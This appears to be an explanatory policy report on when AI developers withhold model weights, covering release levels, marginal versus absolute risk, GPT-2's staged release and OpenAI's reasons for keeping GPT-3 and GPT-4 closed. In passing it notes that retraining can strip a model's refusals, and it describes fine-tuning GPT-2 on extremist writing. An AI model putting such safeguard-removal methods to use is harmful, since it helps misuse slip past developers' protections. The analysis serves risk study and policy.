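# How AI developers have decided when to stop releasing model weights

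## What is a decision to withhold weights, and how can its criteria be checked?

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power to run them can use and alter the model without asking the company that made it.

Some developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights of major models for anyone to download. Others sell access to a model and keep the weights private, and several companies have switched from one practice to the other. The first case of withholding to draw wide attention was GPT-2, a language model whose weights OpenAI published in stages during 2019.

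A developer withholds weights when it has a trained model whose weights it could publish but does not. Sometimes the developer announces the decision and gives a reason, but often it launches a paid service without offering a download. A developer that delays release by six months has also withheld the weights for that time.

### Open weights, open source and access through a service

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence. The standard for "open source" is higher. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI that requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system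 for any purpose. Most well-known downloadable models don't meet this definition. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek as open-weight, and Pythia and OLMo as open source.

The weights matter most for questions of misuse, because a person needs them to repurpose a model. Licence terms offer limited protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

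If a developer lets the public use a closed model, the model runs on the developer's own computers. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers, while the weights stay on those computers. With hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples, the developer trains a version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version through the API. Customers can therefore adapt some closed models, but only in ways the developer permits.

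Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options in six levels, drawing on releases between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement only | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | More access as time passes | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's app or website | Midjourney |
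| API | Requests sent by the user's own software | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) |

More closed release gives the developer more control over misuse, but it makes the system harder for outsiders to audit and study and concentrates power in a few rich companies. The levels do not form a strict sequence, because staged release is a schedule that can run through several of the others, and a developer can restrict hosted, API or downloadable access to approved users. Restricting downloads is the least dependable of these restrictions, since an approved user can pass the weights on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the scale that gives hosted fine-tuning its own level, between the plain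 API and the download.

Publishing a model's weights also does not guarantee that people can use them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people have the money, skill and tools to use it). The paper estimates that running the largest Llama 3.1 model locally took at least eight high-end processors, which cost about $200,000, excluding servers. A free chat page can give far more people access to a closed model, so the word "open" is a poor guide to how many people can use a model, for good or ill.

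### What publication changes

Nobody can recall published weights. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep and share them. A developer that withholds weights can still publish them later, which gives a cautious developer a reason to wait. However, waiting disadvantages researchers and people who would have used the model for defence.

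Released weights also don't include the protections a developer runs outside the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what a company can still do with a closed model after launch: update the safety filters, monitor its use, revoke a customer's access, or shut the system down. Once others run the weights on their own machines, the company can do none of these things. Refusals trained into the model remain in the weights, but others can remove them by retraining the model.

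For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get it to do. In their view, an open-weight model crosses a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. If they are right, a lab can sell access to a model through an API and withhold its weights on safety grounds without contradicting itself.

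How much lower the threshold should be depends on how well the protections on closed models work, and they are far from perfect. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* against assuming that a closed release is inherently safe, and note that hosted fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

### Marginal risk and absolute risk

Labs that cite safety as a reason for withholding weights usually rely on one of two measures of risk, which are easy to confuse. Absolute risk is the total danger a model poses, regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the danger its release adds beyond that of the models and tools people already have.

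Suppose a lab measures how often novices complete a hazardous laboratory task with a model's help. An absolute rule might forbid releasing the weights if the success rate is above 20%. A marginal rule might forbid release if the rate is more than 5 percentage points higher than with the best model already available for download. If novices succeed 30% of the time with the new model and 29% with the best downloadable one, the marginal rule allows release but the absolute rule forbids it. If the rates are 12% and 2%, the absolute rule allows release but the marginal rule forbids it.

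The argument for measuring marginal risk is that withholding something people can get elsewhere protects nobody. Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. The analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could meet it, and states the remaining uncertainty. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They say the procedure cannot settle a release decision alone, because it has no way of weighing added risk against added benefit.

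*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers separately how much capability publication would add for each group of users. It assumes that each group finds a substitute for the withheld system at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). Publication adds capability only if the group has no substitute. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, about 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, so withholding holds back a larger share of defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route, would gain nearly the full capability from publication. The rates are assumptions, and Commey draws no general conclusion in favour of release. The model is useful mainly because it shows that a state agency may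 be able to find a substitute when a lone amateur cannot.

The main objection to the marginal measure is that it allows risk to build up over successive releases. Under the two rules above, if novices start with a success rate of 2% and each new release adds 3 points, every release passes the marginal rule, but the seventh brings the rate to 23%, past the absolute limit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends comparing against a fixed level of tolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "bad risk management policy" for developers to compare a new open-weight release only with their previous one.

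The choice of comparison matters as much as the size of the margin. A model may add a great deal beyond web search, less beyond other downloadable models, and nothing beyond the best closed model. But the owner of a closed model can withdraw it or tighten its filters, so a comparison with closed models may not stay valid. Tse and colleagues keep both fixed red lines that no release may cross and a marginal comparison that determines how much testing a release needs. Using both seems sounder, provided the developer says which one decided the case.

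### How to check a stated criterion

A release criterion is a condition that a model must meet, or must not meet, for its developer to publish the weights. There is no common standard to hold developers to. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open, and Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet articulated risk thresholds specific to open weights. Each decision has to face the developer's own words, and the date of those words comes first. The earliest dated public statement of the criterion earns one of four labels:

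- Set in advance: the developer published the criterion before it decided about the model.
- Given at the decision: the criterion first appeared with the announcement.
- Given afterwards: the criterion appeared only later, for instance in an interview or a court filing.
- Not given: the developer has stated no criterion in public.

Timing matters because someone who already knows a model's score can set the limit on whichever side of it is convenient. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) places setting acceptance criteria before risk assessment. Zhang proposes that developers fix their assumptions about attackers in advance, just as medical researchers file a plan of analysis before they see a trial's results. The same argument applies to the limit itself.

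The labels describe only the public record. Solaiman and colleagues note that developers rarely if ever share how they reach release decisions, so a company whose reason is labeled "given at the decision" may have had a firm private rule for years. A general promise to launch models responsibly counts as a criterion set in advance only if it bears on the publication of weights.

A dated criterion may still not be what moved the company. Commey supposes that a private lab chooses the release option with the highest value of π − χJ, where π is profit, J is the expected harm over time, and χ is the share of that harm the lab counts as its own cost. Such a lab withholds whenever

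(π_closed − π_open) + χ(J_open − J_closed) > 0.

The first bracket is the extra profit from staying closed and the second is the harm avoided. Either can make the sum positive on its own, so we can't tell which one led a lab to withhold a model from the decision alone. Solaiman's survey of releases illustrates this problem. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. But larger models are both more dangerous in the wrong hands and worth more to sell. Cases where the brackets have opposite signs are more informative, such as when a lab withholds a model although publishing would have been more profitable, or keeps one closed after the stated danger has gone.

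Finally, a criterion must allow for both publishing and withholding. One can check this by trying to name a test result that would have reversed the decision. "We publish when it is responsible to do so" fails because no result would contradict it. A promise to publish once tests have proved a model safe also fails, because a lab that took it literally would never publish anything. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but "cannot show that it is safe". A usable criterion specifies a measurement, a limit and what the lab will do when a model crosses that limit.

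### An invented case

A hypothetical company, Larch, published the weights of its first model, and other firms then sold access to it at half Larch's price. In March, Larch announces a rule for its next model. It will carry out malicious fine-tuning, retraining the model to estimate how dangerous others could make it. If the retrained model beats the best downloadable model by more than 10 points on a test of biology laboratory skills, Larch will not publish the weights. In June, the retrained model scores 14 points higher. Larch withholds the weights, citing the rule, and opens a paid API the same day.

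Larch set the criterion in March, before it made its decision in June. The criterion is marginal, and it would have allowed publication if the lead had been 8 points. Larch did what it had said it would do. But it had also just learned how much open weights cost it in sales, and a company with purely commercial motives would have done the same thing in June.

In November a competitor publishes a model that scores only 2 points below Larch's, so the rule no longer prevents Larch from publishing. If Larch now publishes and gives up part of its API income, the safety explanation becomes much more credible. If it stays closed, it has broken no promise, because the rule covered only when Larch would not publish. But sales would still explain the decision, and biology no longer would. Larch might reply that the model is too dangerous to publish whatever competitors have done, which would replace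 a marginal criterion with an absolute one. The new criterion would be labelled "given at the decision" for the November refusal, but "given afterwards" as a defence of what Larch did in June.

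## How did OpenAI decide when to release each size of GPT-2?

OpenAI had not published a rule like Larch's when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given a few opening lines, it could often continue for several coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. It came in four sizes, and the larger versions generally wrote better. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

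When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it released the weights of only the smallest version. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. By November it had released all four versions.

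| Date (2019) | Parameters | Reason OpenAI gave for releasing this version | What it had said beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much smaller model | Only that safety concerns would reduce its publishing (its 2018 Charter) |
| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the largest version, and many others could already train its equal | Only that it would discuss the strategy in six months |
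| 20 August | 774 million | Beneficial uses, little sign of misuse, lessons from research partners | It hoped research on bias, detection and misuse would give it the confidence to publish more |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more credible than the 774-million version's, no strong evidence of misuse, help for detection research | It would release in a few months unless partners' findings or misuse changed the plan |

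(OpenAI first counted the three smaller versions at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.)

### How the plan took shape

The first decision rested on staff's impressions of the model. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, gives an account based on interviews with OpenAI staff, identified by pseudonyms, and describes nothing like a test with a pass mark. "Cameron", a senior employee, recalled that during 2018 people around the company tried out the model and wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Some urged OpenAI not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used the model to generate fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport, then shared the samples with colleagues, who became more alarmed.

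Cameron gave two motives besides the danger. First, OpenAI wanted to make a symbolic break from the default of publishing everything. Second, its staff wanted to frame how people discussed the technology before Google did. In January 2019 Google researchers had mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as a possible use of a related design, and OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish in the usual way.

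OpenAI did not use the term "staged release" in February. Shevlane notes that the policy at first looked like a partial release, and that OpenAI described it as a series of stages only in May. OpenAI then listed what it had considered for the 355-million-parameter version, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human work this took, how soon others might publish a similar model, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It did not say how it weighed these factors or what level of any factor would have changed its decision. It promised to share its "heuristics for release decisions" at the six-month mark.

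In August OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version with a follow-up post. Some of the post's findings were reasons not to release it. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It also thought a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing ones reached only the low to mid 90s. The reasons for release were that the model had beneficial uses and misuse was scarce.

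### The evidence behind the last release

OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, the day ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported it. OpenAI listed five findings. Two supported release, as readers found the largest version's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Two weighed against it, as extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and software could not detect its output reliably enough. The fifth was that researchers lacked standards for studying bias. OpenAI's accompanying report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), gives the details.

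Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch surveyed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, about how credible they found GPT-2's articles. The first series of surveys began on 24 July, with 125 people reading each text, according to the methods appendix of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). The researchers picked the most readable three or four of every 20 outputs, as a human propagandist might. Readers rated articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They rated articles from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real articles.

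In a second study, no one selected the stories by hand. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all continuing the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray material such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total, which could range from 3 to 12, into a score from 1 to 10.

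The mean scores were 6.07 for the model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the one with 1.5 billion. The last increase, of 0.19 points, was not statistically significant. OpenAI said this small increase made it more inclined to release the largest model.

The result is weaker than it looks. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. The largest version also produced more of the most convincing stories, with 19 of its 200 readers giving top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. Someone running a disinformation campaign can discard the bad outputs, so the best ones matter more than the average. All the stories were also about the same event, so the result may not hold for other topics.

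OpenAI compared the new model with its previous release, which also lets risk accumulate from one release to the next. The larger gain, 0.65 points, came with the version OpenAI published in August, but the study that measured it dates from October.

OpenAI's simplest detector of GPT-2 text used the frequency of words and word pairs. GPT-2 wrote half of the test texts, so guessing would score 50%. The detector correctly classified 88% of texts when the smallest version wrote that half, and 74% when the largest did. These figures rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 chose each word from only its 40 most likely candidates. OpenAI built a better detector by retraining an existing language model, RoBERTa, which reached about 95% accuracy on text from the largest version. Accuracy fell below 90% for passages shorter than about 70 words, which would include many social media posts.

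OpenAI judged 95% accuracy too low for a detector to work alone, but released the model anyway. If a website received a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but would also flag 49,500 posts by people. About five in six of the posts it flagged would therefore be written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be.

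Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: right-wing extremist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist. They compared the vocabulary and topics of the models' output with those of the original writing. The retrained models quickly picked up each ideology's terms and mostly produced text that matched its positions. In a small test, retraining also made the text much harder for an existing detector to catch. But the detector almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flagged texts from one account would justify suspicion.

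OpenAI's two other academic partners were still doing their research when it published the largest version. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying how well software could detect text from retrained models.

The partners were not fully independent. Under the standard agreement, a partner had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which could be refused only on safety grounds. Later writers worried that auditors under such arrangements might lose access if they reported unflattering results, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose the auditors. OpenAI's agreement did not keep the Middlebury findings from the public.

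OpenAI looked for signs of misuse on public websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but none seemed to be writing code to do it, and most understood little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage of GPT-2, and it had declined by May.

Forum monitoring cannot reveal much about state agencies or sophisticated criminals, whom Solaiman and colleagues considered most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. This gap is less serious because the researchers expected staged release to restrain mainly attackers of low and moderate skill, whom OpenAI was monitoring. But OpenAI could observe only how those attackers used the smaller versions.

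### What would have stopped the largest version?

OpenAI gave its reasons for each of the first three releases when it made the decision. Its Charter had predicted that it would publish less, but didn't say what it would hold back. In May, before the release of the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI expressed a hope but didn't specify a result.

The last release was different. In August, eleven weeks before it, OpenAI wrote that it planned to publish the largest version "in a few months", but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. This condition applied to particular weights, so it counts as *set in advance*, but OpenAI did not say how bad a finding or how much misuse would be enough to change the plan. OpenAI first argued in November that the credibility gain was small, so that reason was *given at the decision*.

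OpenAI released the model even though a partner had shown that it could write extremist propaganda, and even though OpenAI's detectors were less accurate than it had said a deployed system would need to be. The remaining things that might have stopped the release are a large jump in the credibility of the model's text, or actual misuse.

If the largest version had scored 7.4 in the survey, repeating the earlier gain of 0.65, OpenAI might have waited to release it. But other groups had released larger language models since August, and Solaiman and colleagues had already written that motivated attackers could replicate the results whatever OpenAI did. Even if spammers had adopted the 774-million-parameter version, withholding the largest version would have done little to stop them, assuming it was barely better, as the survey suggested.

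The case for stopping was strongest if attackers were trying to use the 774-million-parameter version but its quality held them back, and if the largest version was good enough to remove that obstacle. OpenAI had noticed one such obstacle, which was that GPT-2 still needed considerable human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages. A test of how much editing each version's output needed would have measured this directly. The second Cornell study came closest to such a test, because nobody picked out the better stories.

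Even a bad result might not have stopped the release, because OpenAI was strongly inclined to follow its plan. Although others had published larger models, OpenAI said it kept to its "original staged release plan" to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. In November, Solaiman and colleagues still described an "urgent need" for principled ways to weigh harms against benefits before publication.

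### Copies by outsiders

OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped that its approach would limit how many did so at first. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced it.

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019), an undergraduate working alone, described training a model of the largest size at the Technical University of Munich. It took about 200 hours of work, €600–800 of personal spending and a large amount of computing time donated by Google. Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone offered a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after talking with other researchers.

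Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 in size and design that specialised in news articles. Rowan Zellers of the Grover team wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that training the largest version cost about $35,000. The team published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied. It also put up a public web demo. *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector* (Fly, 2019) likened the demo to a back door to the full-size GPT-2. The team later published the largest version too, explaining in its documentation (reproduced by ecosyste.ms) that several other large models were already public and it saw little harm in adding one.

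The most direct challenge came from two master's students at Brown University who had no experience of language modelling. They adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, and trained a copy with 1.5 billion parameters. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, valued the computing time, which Google had provided, at about $50,000. Their model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard tests they ran. They published the weights in August, after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version, and argued that delaying release could work only if such models were hard to copy. In 2023, people were still downloading their substitute for OpenAI's unpublished dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

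From then on, anyone could get a model as large as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI had delayed its release for about six months by then, and waiting at least two more months protected very little, though it gave the Cornell team time to finish its second study.

The episode also shows how hard it is to sustain a delay in releasing models, because a single group can end it by publishing. OpenAI's example did influence others, since Leahy, Hugging Face and the Grover team all withheld models for a time. But if six groups each had an independent one-in-five chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would publish would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%.

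### Hype, research and a rehearsal

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, described a largely negative reaction among academics who work on language. They thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press coverage. Press reports called the model "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. Zellers added that OpenAI had given journalists a demo of the most capable version, while researchers working on defences at first got only a weaker version.

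The interviews in Shevlane's thesis support part of this complaint. OpenAI did want attention, but Cameron said the aim was to change how researchers publish. OpenAI had no GPT-2 sales to protect, because its paid API came only with GPT-3, so the commercial explanation is weaker than it would be for a model with paying customers. Publicity is still valuable to a company, and the interviews cannot rule out that it played a part.

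A second complaint was that withholding the weights hurt people defending against fake text. A reviewer of the Grover paper for NeurIPS (2019), a machine-learning conference, wrote that much of the "heat" OpenAI received concerned the use of such models as detectors. Zellers argued that Grover detected fake news well because it could also write it, so defenders needed the weights. OpenAI's experiments partly contradict this. RoBERTa, which is not built to generate text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same capacity. It needed samples of GPT-2's writing to learn from, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 per model and setting in May. However, samples from the original model are a poor guide to what attackers will produce after retraining it. Defenders can study that properly only if they can retrain the model too, which OpenAI had let few outsiders do.

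Zellers also doubted the danger, arguing that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could reliably write a full article of human quality, and that keeping propaganda on message still took a lot of human labour. A serious adversary could afford to train a bigger model. The monitoring results fit this view, at least for the attackers OpenAI could see. By contrast, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* objected to the assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself.

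OpenAI's main reply held even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. Cameron told Shevlane that AI was advancing fast, and that if the field did not start changing its habits while doing so seemed like "a big joke", it would not be ready in five years, when it mattered. On this view, the delay was practice, best done while mistakes would do little harm. This answers the charge that the danger was unproven, and it agrees with OpenAI's description of the decision as an experiment. It fits less well with the warnings about fake news and spam that OpenAI put first in February. If those warnings were a false alarm, people may be less willing to believe the next one.

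Jack Clark, who helped write both the announcement and the report, later had related doubts. In a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he wrote that it is hard to predict when AI risks will arrive and how severe they will be, and that using imagined future risks to justify present policy is "a big problem".

GPT-2 was an unusually hard model on which to practice delaying a release. Copying it cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the delay would last only if students and small laboratories chose not to release their own copies. Far fewer groups could copy a model that costs millions to train, and the speed with which outsiders copied GPT-2 is little evidence of how long that would take them.

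## Why did OpenAI and Anthropic keep their language models closed?

OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, was much harder to copy. It had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and offered access through an API in June, but did not publish the weights or promise to. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has not released the weights of any of its Claude models.

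OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that urged its researchers to publish. Its founders discussed becoming less open within weeks of announcing it, though keeping GPT-3 closed looked like a reversal to outsiders.

### What the founders said in public and in private

In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish "papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents, but it did not mention trained weights. Three days earlier, Elon Musk had written to his co-chair, Sam Altman, that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

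OpenAI's original announcement said it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. OpenAI's page no longer includes "safely", although the word would help the company show that its openness always had limits.

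Three weeks after the announcement, a correspondent sent Musk an essay arguing that developing AI openly could be dangerous, and Musk forwarded it to three colleagues. The essay warned that AI might improve very suddenly and that an unsafe system might be easier to build than a safe one. If so, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe one. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman on 2 January 2016 that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should benefit from the finished technology but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

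OpenAI (2024) made this exchange public on 5 March 2024, in response to a lawsuit from Musk. The passage it quoted stops just before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". So Sutskever expected safety to justify closing later, and valued openness in the meantime partly because it attracted staff.

Other emails from the period also mention safety. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that giving research away was best for now but that OpenAI might later delay sharing something dangerous.

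In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's company Tesla, warned Musk in an email that OpenAI could not match Google's spending. He added that OpenAI might even be helping Google "for free" by working in the open, since Google could copy any advance and run it at a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, writing that Karpathy was "exactly right".

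OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, and Clark (2018), then at OpenAI, attached it to his testimony to the US Congress on 18 April. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It did not mention competition or money as reasons. Willison compared OpenAI's tax filings and found that in the same year it removed a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities" from its mission statement.

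### How GPT-3 differed from GPT-2

In March 2019, less than a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a capped return, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing. A draft of the new company's announcement still said OpenAI was focusing on research and "not commercial products". OpenAI released its first commercial product, the GPT-3 API, 15 months later.

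On 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave developers and possible customers three reasons for offering an API instead of the weights. The first was that revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work.

The second reason was the size of the models, which made them expensive to run and hard for anyone but larger companies to use. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes, compared with 3 for the largest GPT-2. Size was a good reason to offer a service but a poor reason to withhold the weights, because OpenAI could have offered the service and released the weights too. When OpenAI (2024) described the decision to a US government agency four years later, it repeated the other two reasons and left this one out.

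The third reason was misuse. OpenAI could cut off an API customer, but could not adjust access to a model with published weights "if it turns out to have harmful applications". OpenAI later revised the page, but this passage dates from the launch, when VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quoted it. Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI asked how risky and open-ended it was and who would use it. OpenAI also promised to end access for spam, harassment, radicalisation and fake grassroots campaigns.

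This control proved useful. OpenAI told the government agency in 2024 that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done this if the weights had been public. But this evidence came years after the decision and concerned later models. In 2020 OpenAI reported no test showing that GPT-3 was too dangerous to publish. It argued that harmful uses were hard to predict, which is true of any capable general-purpose model.

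OpenAI had also been uncertain about the harm GPT-2 might do, but it delayed that release only temporarily and treated a lack of evidence of harm as a reason to publish. With GPT-3, uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to keep the model closed indefinitely. It set no review date and named no finding that would lead it to publish the model. It promised to "broaden access over time", but through the API.

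In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for its own products, while API customers kept their access. The licence gave OpenAI another commercial reason to stay closed, since Microsoft would have had little incentive to pay for a model that its rivals could download. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers, which alleges that in 2021 Microsoft gained rights to commercialise every model OpenAI developed during their agreement, except artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most valuable work.

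OpenAI gave its reasons for keeping GPT-3 closed when it made the decision. Revenue and safety both favoured offering the model through an API, so the choice alone cannot show which mattered more. A partial test came in 2022, when Meta made OPT-175B available to researchers and the BigScience project published BLOOM. Both models were about the size of GPT-3, so publishing GPT-3 would probably have added less risk than in 2020, although size is only a rough guide to ability. OpenAI still kept it closed. That is consistent with protecting revenue, but OpenAI had never hidden that motive, and it had not promised to reconsider if others published similar models.

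### Competition and GPT-4

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it withheld the model's weights. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it also declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of transparency, but gave no date.

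Vincent's interview with Sutskever, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, appeared the next day. Sutskever said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became more potent. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he replied: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said publishing AI made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful.

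In Stanford eCorner's clip *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (April 2023), an interviewer at Stanford University asks Sutskever whether safety or the need for money drove the decision to close. Sutskever answers that safety was not the reason, because current capability was "still not that high", and that the field was in "the competitive phase". As an example of a model too powerful to publish, Sutskever describes one that could set up a biological research laboratory on request, doing the paperwork, renting the space and hiring the technicians. This is the most concrete description of a limit in any of these statements, but Sutskever offers it as an illustration and accepts that people could debate where the limit lies.

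These answers are credible because safety would have been a more flattering explanation. They also weaken OpenAI's 2020 argument about misuse. If GPT-4 wasn't dangerous enough for safety to be the main reason for keeping it closed, the less capable GPT-3 presumably wasn't either. OpenAI could reply that safety was one of several real considerations in 2020, even if it would not have been decisive alone.

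OpenAI gave no separate reason for withholding GPT-4's weights, but publishing them would have revealed the model's size and design, which it was trying to keep secret. Its explanation for that secrecy therefore applies to the weights too, and was *given at the decision*.

Sutskever also predicted that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, Altman said OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss language models in August 2025.

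### What *Musk v. OpenAI* added

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. The case made many private messages public, including Karpathy's warning about helping Google.

Some of the messages show that executives saw openness as a way to compete. In 2022 they were worried about Stability AI, a company that published the weights of its image generator. Heath quotes Sutskever complaining that OpenAI's open-source work was a "side show" and did not go far enough to "really hurt stability". Mira Murati, a senior executive, saw open releases as a way to reach more developers, keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition, but she objected to rushing out a model merely because Stability was about to publish a similar one. The messages show that commercial strategy could favour publishing weights as well as withholding them, though they do not explain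 the decisions on GPT-3 or GPT-4.

At the trial in May 2026, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had publicly removed an "open source" aim from its founding documents in 2022 and that it stayed closed to avoid speeding up competitors, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The report is a hurried paraphrase, so the exact wording is uncertain, but it agrees with what Sutskever said in 2023.

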